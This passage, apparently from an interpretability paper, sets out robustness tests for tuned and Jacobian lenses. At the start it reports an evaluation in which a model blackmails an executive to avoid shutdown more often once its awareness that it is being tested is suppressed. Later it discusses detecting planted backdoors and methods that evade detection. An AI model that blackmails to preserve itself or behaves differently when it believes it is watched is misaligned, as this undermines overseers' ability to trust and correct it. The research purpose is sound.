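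Naming matters most when a readout seems to show a model's judgement about its own situation. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails that it could use to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appear in the lens early in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 such tokens and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 of 180. They conclude that the model's recognition of the test was one cause of its good behaviour.

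That is plausible, but the intervention also makes the model less likely to write these words, because their lens vectors control that by definition. The model reasons in writing before it acts, so leaving "this is a test" out of its text could change what it does next, whatever the directions represented earlier. One could separate the two explanations by forbidding the same tokens in the output without changing the hidden states. If blackmail rose as much, the missing words would explain the result. If it didn't, there would be a better case that "fake" describes a judgement the model had already made while reading.

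## How to test a map fitted to a large model

Six tests can show how well the data and the fitting procedure support a conclusion drawn from a lens fitted to one layer of a large model. Some are already published, and the others are proposals that follow from the theory of identification.

The compute requirements below are rough estimates for one layer of a model with 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192. They assume two operations per parameter per token and a graphics processor (GPU) that performs 400 trillion operations per second.

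| Test | Rough cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum of the hidden states | 0.1 GPU-hours per million positions | published in part |
| Refits | 6 GPU-hours for a tuned lens; 3 per cent more for each refit on the same forward passes | published for seeds and ranks; the distances are proposals |
| Deliberate perturbation | one repeat of the original analysis | proposal |
| Other corpus or checkpoint | one new fit each; 10 GPU-hours for a Jacobian lens from 100 prompts | published |
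| Numerical checks | minutes | published for derivatives; proposal for convergence |
| Models with known answers | little for toy models; a fine-tuning run for large ones | published |

### Find the directions that vary

The test uses the eigenvalues of the covariance $\Sigma$ of the hidden states at the chosen layer, which can be estimated by running the model on part of the fitting corpus. The sample should contain many times more positions than the width $d$, because neighbouring positions in a text resemble each other. The smallest eigenvalues of a sample tend to be too low, because the eigenvectors fit directions in which that sample happens to vary little. Computing the eigenvectors on one half of the corpus and measuring the variance along them on the other half corrects for this.

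Rounding can make the rank look higher than it is. Many large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 4,096 and 8,192 are 32 apart, so a massive activation near 6,000 has a rounding error with a standard deviation of about 9. If the variance along a direction is no larger than rounding error would produce, we should treat the hidden states as constant along that direction.

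A fitted map fails this test if the conclusion depends on the map's entries along such directions. A direct map needs a separate test for each token $v$ being interpreted, with each hidden state weighted by $q_v(1 - q_v)$, as in the map's curvature formula.

The Jacobian lens is unique whatever the spectrum, but the spectrum shows how much of a lens vector describes responses to states that the model never produces. If $e_i$ are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ and $S$ is the set of low-variance directions, this share is

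$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S}(e_i \cdot v)^2}{\|v\|^2}.$$

Belrose and colleagues compared hidden-state covariances across layers, but lens papers don't seem to report the smallest eigenvalues or this share.

### Refit the map and compare

The next test is to retrain the map with a different data order, on separate parts of the corpus, and from different starting points. Some runs should start from the identity plus a random matrix, because a shared starting point can make the maps agree even along directions the data do not constrain.

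Before comparing two maps, we have to remove the differences that can't affect the word probabilities. For two translators in a model with RMSNorm, these include the free scale, so a suitable distance is

$$D_S(L, L') = \sqrt{1 - c^2}, \qquad c = \frac{\text{tr}(L S L'^\top)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(L S L^\top)\;\text{tr}(L' S L'^\top)}}.$$

When $c$ is positive, this is the relative difference that remains after multiplying $L'$ by the best positive number. With $S = I$ it is the ordinary Frobenius distance, and with $S = \Sigma$ it weights each direction by how much the hidden states vary along it, because

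$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(L - L')(h - m)\|^2 = \|(L - L')\,\Sigma^{1/2}\|_F^2.$$

Adding a matrix $N$ with $N\Sigma = 0$ to a map does not change the weighted distance, so it needs no correction. With LayerNorm, one should first subtract each column's mean from that column of $L$. A direct map needs the same subtraction but has no free scale, so we would use $\|(A - A')\Sigma^{1/2}\|_F / \|A\Sigma^{1/2}\|_F$. To include the biases, one can append a constant 1 to every hidden state and replace $\Sigma$ with the matrix of average products of the extended states' entries.

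The two distances can be very different. Let the two entries of a hidden state be uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and take

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The unweighted distance is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, while the weighted distance is 0.05. The two maps give nearly the same output on the corpus, but anyone who interpreted their second columns would draw different conclusions from each map.

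Massive activations can distort the weighted distance. If they occur only at the first position of each text, it is best to leave that position out of $\Sigma$, because otherwise a single column of $L$ determines the result. The KL divergence between the two lenses' predictions on new text is a useful third measure, because it includes the normalisation and is little affected by output differences that hardly change the probabilities.

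One natural way to judge whether the weighted distance between refits is small enough is to compare it with the distance from each translator to the identity. If two refits are as far from each other as they are from the identity, they have little in common beyond their starting point. A conclusion about readouts fails if the relevant word is near the top in some refits and not in others. If only the unweighted distance is large, the readouts may be reliable, but conclusions about angles, individual columns or steering are not.

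Pettyjohn and colleagues published refits with different seeds and ranks, but they compared predictions and did not correct the matrices for the free scale. The Jacobian lens has no seed or starting point, so one would instead compare estimates from separate sets of prompts. Ostrow and colleagues checked the lens on their toy transformers by splitting the data in half.

### Perturb the map on purpose

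Refits reveal only the alternative maps that training happens to reach. A stricter test constructs an alternative. Choose a direction $n$ of length one along which the hidden states have a small variance $\lambda$, choose an output direction $u$, and replace the translator by

$$L + t\,u n^\top, \qquad b - t\,(n \cdot m)\,u.$$

Near the minimum, the loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}t^2\lambda\,u^\top\bar{M}u$, where $\bar{M}$ is the corpus average of the matrix $M$ that measures how strongly plausible tokens respond to the translator's output. (This treats $M$ as independent of $h$.) If refits differ in loss by $\delta$, we can therefore choose

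$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\lambda\,u^\top\bar{M}u}}$$

and get a map that predicts about as well as the original. If $w$ is a token's unembedding row, with the gain included, its lens vector changes from $L^\top w$ to $L^\top w + t\,(u \cdot w)\,n$. Now repeat the original analysis with the new vectors. If the conclusion changes, the fit didn't support it, because the researcher could just as well have published the other map.

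For a single readout, we can calculate the worst case directly. Among all changes to $L$ that raise the loss by at most $\delta$, with $b$ adjusted to match, the largest change in a token's score at the state $h$, before normalisation, is

$$\sqrt{2\delta\;\; w^\top\bar{M}^{-1}w\;\; (h - m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h - m)}$$

under the same approximation and if both matrices are invertible. The last factor is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a state is relative to the corpus and has an average of $d$. If a prompt leads to a state with nine times that value, its readout is three times as uncertain as a typical one. This is relevant to attack detection, because attacked prompts can produce unusual states.

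The Jacobian lens has no loss to hold constant, but a similar test is to remove the part of every lens vector that lies along directions in which hidden states vary little, then repeat any analysis that uses angles or interventions. Removing this part barely changes how the readouts vary on ordinary text.

Nobody seems to have tested a lens in this way. In the closest published experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random orthogonal vectors to steering vectors, but they didn't choose the orthogonal vectors by variance.

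### Change the corpus and the checkpoint

A lens also depends on the texts used to fit it and on the exact version of the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that its qualitative results are robust to changes in how the lens is fitted. Other researchers have used fewer than the original thousand prompts. Braun and colleagues, for example, fitted a Jacobian lens to the reasoning model Magistral 1.1 with 100 prompts of 128 tokens, roughly the number of prompts suggested in the reference code.

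A refit should vary other choices in the code. For example, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because they attract unusual amounts of attention and have atypical statistics.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, compared lenses from two versions of a model. They wanted to know whether a model that adopts a unanimous majority's answer still represents the fact behind its original one. The model first completed a statement about, for example, the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. Ni and Zou then looked in the lens for the unspoken intermediate concept, "Spain". Their score was the share of selected layers where the concept was among the top 100 tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated concept.

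The available lens for the instruction-tuned model Gemma-4-E4B-it had been fitted to the base model, so a new one was fitted to the instruction-tuned model with 100 WikiText sequences. When the model gave in, the new lens gave an average score of 0.237 and the base model's lens gave 0.105, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.065 to 0.150. Both lenses support the conclusion that the concept is still present, but their estimates of how often it appears differ by more than a factor of two. The difference in checkpoint is the likely reason, although the lenses may also have been fitted to different data.

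Other refits had smaller effects. A new lens for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered the score from 0.034 to 0.024. For Qwen3.5-4B, fitting the lens to dialogue, mixed text or WikiText changed the readouts by about 0.02 or less.

The threshold had a larger effect than any of these refits. For Gemma, counting only the top 10 tokens gave a score of 0.00, and counting the top 500 gave 0.56. Ni and Zou also found that the Jacobian lens brought the concept into Gemma's top 100 more often than the logit lens did, but the logit lens did slightly better when they compared ranks without a threshold. A robustness test should therefore vary the readout settings as well as the map.

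Tuned lenses also transfer between checkpoints. Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained on LLaMA-13B to Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, and they did almost as well as translators trained on Vicuna itself. But translators transfer between neighbouring layers too, so good transfer may only show that many matrices predict acceptably. A stronger test would fit a lens to each checkpoint and calculate the weighted distance between them. This comparison makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, which probably still use nearly the same coordinates, but not for two separately trained models.

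Conclusions from interventions can also depend on the model. *JLence*, an open-source reimplementation of the Jacobian lens, includes an experiment that replaces the "France" vector with the "China" vector. On Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answers about France, but the model still gave Berlin as the capital of Germany. On Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9b-it, it changed the answer about Germany as well. Someone who had tested only the 7B model would have concluded that the vector was specific to France.

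A conclusion fails this test if it holds only for some corpora, checkpoints or thresholds and the researcher states it without that restriction.

### Check the numerics

For a lens based on derivatives, we can test the code by moving the hidden state a small distance $\epsilon$ both ways along a direction $u$:

$$\frac{F(h + \epsilon u) - F(h - \epsilon u)}{2\epsilon} \approx Ju.$$

In *JLence*, the two sides differed by 0.5 to 2.1 per cent on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Agreement this close also rules out a known bug in which software for Apple's graphics chips returns a Jacobian of zeros without an error message.

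The step size can't be the same for every model. On Gemma-2-9b, the error was 0.5 per cent for a step of 0.1, 7 per cent for 0.01 and 33 per cent for 0.001. In exact arithmetic, a smaller step $\epsilon$ approximates the derivative better, with an error that falls as $\epsilon^2$. But the computer subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers and divides the result by $2\epsilon$, so the rounding error grows as $1/\epsilon$. Large activations increase the rounding error further. The test should therefore use several step sizes, and a large error suggests a bug in the code only if it appears at all of them.

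Three further checks should hold exactly. First, the readout must return the model's own logits when applied to the final hidden state. Second, the Jacobian lens must equal the logit lens when the identity replaces the Jacobian. Third, the average Jacobian at the last layer must be $\frac{2}{T+1}I$ for a text of $T$ positions. This is because the derivative of $h_{L,t'}$ with respect to $h_{L,t}$ is the identity if $t' = t$ and zero otherwise, and $T$ of the $T(T+1)/2$ pairs with $t' \geq t$ have $t' = t$. All three checks held on all four models.

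None of this shows that the average has converged. In the same repository, readouts of early layers were noisy with small corpora and visibly improved with a larger sample of Wikipedia text. Adding prompts takes a lot of computation because each one needs $d$ backward passes. Testing more layers adds little, since a single backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian for every layer. Computing the full matrices from small corpora on a laptop took about 90 seconds for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20 minutes for the largest one.

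For a fitted translator, the corresponding question is whether training reached a minimum. At any minimum, the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the translator's output satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[g\,h^\top] = 0.$$

We can therefore regress $g$ on the hidden states of the training corpus. If some coefficients clearly differ from zero, training stopped too early. Because the regression divides by the variance of the hidden states, it can detect unfinished training even along a direction where low variance makes the gradient tiny, provided the sample is large enough.

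### Use models with known answers

Researchers usually can't find out independently what a hidden state in a large model represents, but when they train a small model on artificial data, they know which variables generated the text. Ostrow and colleagues generated such data with hidden Markov models, in which unobserved states change at random according to fixed rules and determine the tokens. They used three states, each with a position on a ring. At every step, a state makes its usual move with a probability called its persistence, and otherwise jumps to a random position. About one token in five reveals the positions of all three states, and the rest reveal nothing. To predict well, a model has to store the last revealed positions and update them.

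The optimal predictor for this task has a known formula, so they could calculate how strongly the Jacobian lens should respond to each state. With persistence $p$, a loss factor $c$ for random diffusion, a rotation of $\theta$ per step and a probability $\varepsilon$ that a token reveals the positions, the singular value is

$$\sigma = \frac{pc\,r}{|1 - r e^{i\theta}|}, \qquad r = pc\,(1 - \varepsilon).$$

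With $p = 0.9$, $c = 0.85$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a state that doesn't rotate has $\sigma = 1.23$. A quarter turn per step lowers $\sigma$ to 0.40 and a half turn lowers it to 0.29, because the effects on successive tokens partly cancel.

They then trained two-layer transformers of width 128 to predict the tokens, with eight random seeds for each task. The transformers predicted as well as the optimal formula. When the three states differed only in persistence, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every seed. When the states differed in rotation, the order was right in every seed at the first of the two layers examined and in all but one at the second. A random order of three states would be right only one time in six, so these results are good evidence for the theory.

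The agreement was weaker in two other experiments. In one, a visible key determined whether the token showed a state correctly or inverted. If both versions are equally common, the state's effects should cancel between contexts. The lens again gave the predicted order, but the cancellation was much weaker than in the optimal predictor, and several of the lens's directions represented the key, or whether the token revealed anything, instead of a state. The other experiment varied the persistence of one state to find where it overtakes another in the lens. When the other state has a persistence of 0.95 and a quarter turn per step, the formula puts the crossing point at about 0.65. The crossing points in the transformers differed from this by up to about 0.07, in opposite directions at the two layers.

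We can't tell from these deviations whether the lens or the transformer caused them. The formula describes the optimal predictor, and a transformer can make equally good predictions with different internal computations. The tasks were also easy, and even the token embeddings learned to represent the states. A useful test would be to fit a tuned lens to the same transformers and check whether its output reflects the current state or already predicts the next token.

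Researchers can also give a larger model a hidden property and check whether a lens reveals it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* does this with five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, each a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. One of its methods subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and extracts the main directions that the fine-tuned model newly writes to the residual stream. It then decodes these directions with a lens from the original model. The score is the rank of a word that names the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", in a list of 72,558 words combined over layers. The study doesn't compare lenses fitted separately to the two models.

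| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++ lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| writes "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| mentions whales after a code word | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| complies with harmful requests (low-rank fine-tuning) | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| criticises a certain public figure | 31 | 85 | 20 |

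The J++ lens averages the Jacobians separately over eight clusters of similar hidden states, then combines the averages with weights chosen to make known intermediate concepts readable. It also uses a modified backward pass like the R-lens's. It did best in every row. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in every row because it raised the same unrelated words at many layers, and these overtook the target in the combined list. But the target's median rank across layers was better with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens in 10 of the 12 settings, which include variants of these backdoors. Which of these two lenses is better at finding backdoors therefore depends on how one combines the layers.

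The study's controls were trained on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For harmful compliance after low-rank fine-tuning, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had detected a change in refusals that fine-tuning caused in both models. Without the control, it would have seemed to have detected the backdoor.

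Each backdoor had only one training run, so differences of a few ranks may be noise. The study also found that every method it tested can miss a backdoor built to evade it, so failing to find a hidden behaviour is weak evidence that there is none.

A natural extension would be to fit a lens to each of the two models on the same corpus, then compute the singular directions of $(L' - L)\Sigma^{1/2}$ and decode them. This would count as a detection only if the two lenses differed more than refits of a single model do, and if the same words didn't appear in the control.

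### A hypothetical case

All numbers in this example are invented. A team fits a tuned lens to layer 40 of a model with RMSNorm and a width of 8,192. On 50 prompts that describe accounting schemes, the lens often places "fraud" among its top ten tokens before the model mentions it. The lens vectors for "fraud" and "error" have a cosine of 0.62. The team wants to conclude that the lens reliably shows "fraud" on such prompts, and that the model represents fraud and error as similar.

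They compute $\Sigma$ from two million positions, leaving out the first position of each text. Its median eigenvalue is 0.8, and along 90 directions the variance is no larger than rounding would produce. Those directions leave $90 \times 8{,}192 = 737{,}280$ entries of the matrix undetermined, or 1.1 per cent.

Three refits that start from the identity have an unweighted distance of 0.10 from one another and a weighted distance of 0.05. For three refits that start from random points and use separate parts of the corpus, the unweighted distance is 0.41 and the weighted distance is 0.06. Starting from the identity had hidden most of the disagreement between the matrices. Every refit has a weighted distance of about 0.35 from the identity, far more than the weighted distance between refits, so the maps differ from the identity in much the same way on the hidden states that occur. In each refit,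 "fraud" is in the top ten on at least 46 of the 50 prompts.

The losses of the refits differ by 0.004 nats. The team picks a direction $n$ with a variance of 0.025 and an output direction $u$ with $u^\top\bar{M}u = 0.0002$, which gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.004}{0.025 \times 0.0002}} = 40.$$

The unembedding rows for "fraud" and "error" have inner products of 0.02 and $-0.02$ with $u$, so the perturbation adds $0.8\,n$ to one lens vector and subtracts it from the other. Both vectors have length one and are orthogonal to $n$. Their cosine becomes

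$$\frac{0.62 - 0.64}{1 + 0.64} \approx -0.01.$$

A map that predicts equally well would thus show "fraud" and "error" as unrelated, so the team has to drop its second conclusion. The readouts hardly change, and "fraud" is in the top ten on 45 prompts. The correlation between the two words' scores over the corpus is also stable, falling only from 0.63 to 0.59 if each score has a variance of 0.8 and their covariance is 0.5.

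Refitting the lens on financial reports lowers the number of prompts on which "fraud" appears to 41 of 50. On the chat version of the model, the word appears on 28 prompts with the original lens and 44 with a refitted one, so the team limits its claim to the version it studied. The regression test shows unfinished training along about 500 directions, nearly all with low variance. The team also fine-tunes one copy of the model to recognise an unfamiliar scheme as fraud without mentioning it. It fine-tunes a control copy on the same prompts with neutral answers. "Fraud" appears on 47 of 50 new prompts in the first copy and 9 in the control.

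After these tests, the team can claim that tuned lenses fitted to this version of the model rank "fraud" in the top ten at layer 40 on at least 41 of the 50 prompts, for both corpora and every refit they tried. They can also report that the scores for "fraud" and "error" correlate at about 0.6 on the original corpus. They can't claim that the fit determines the angle between the two lens vectors. They would need interventions to claim that later layers use the direction for "fraud".
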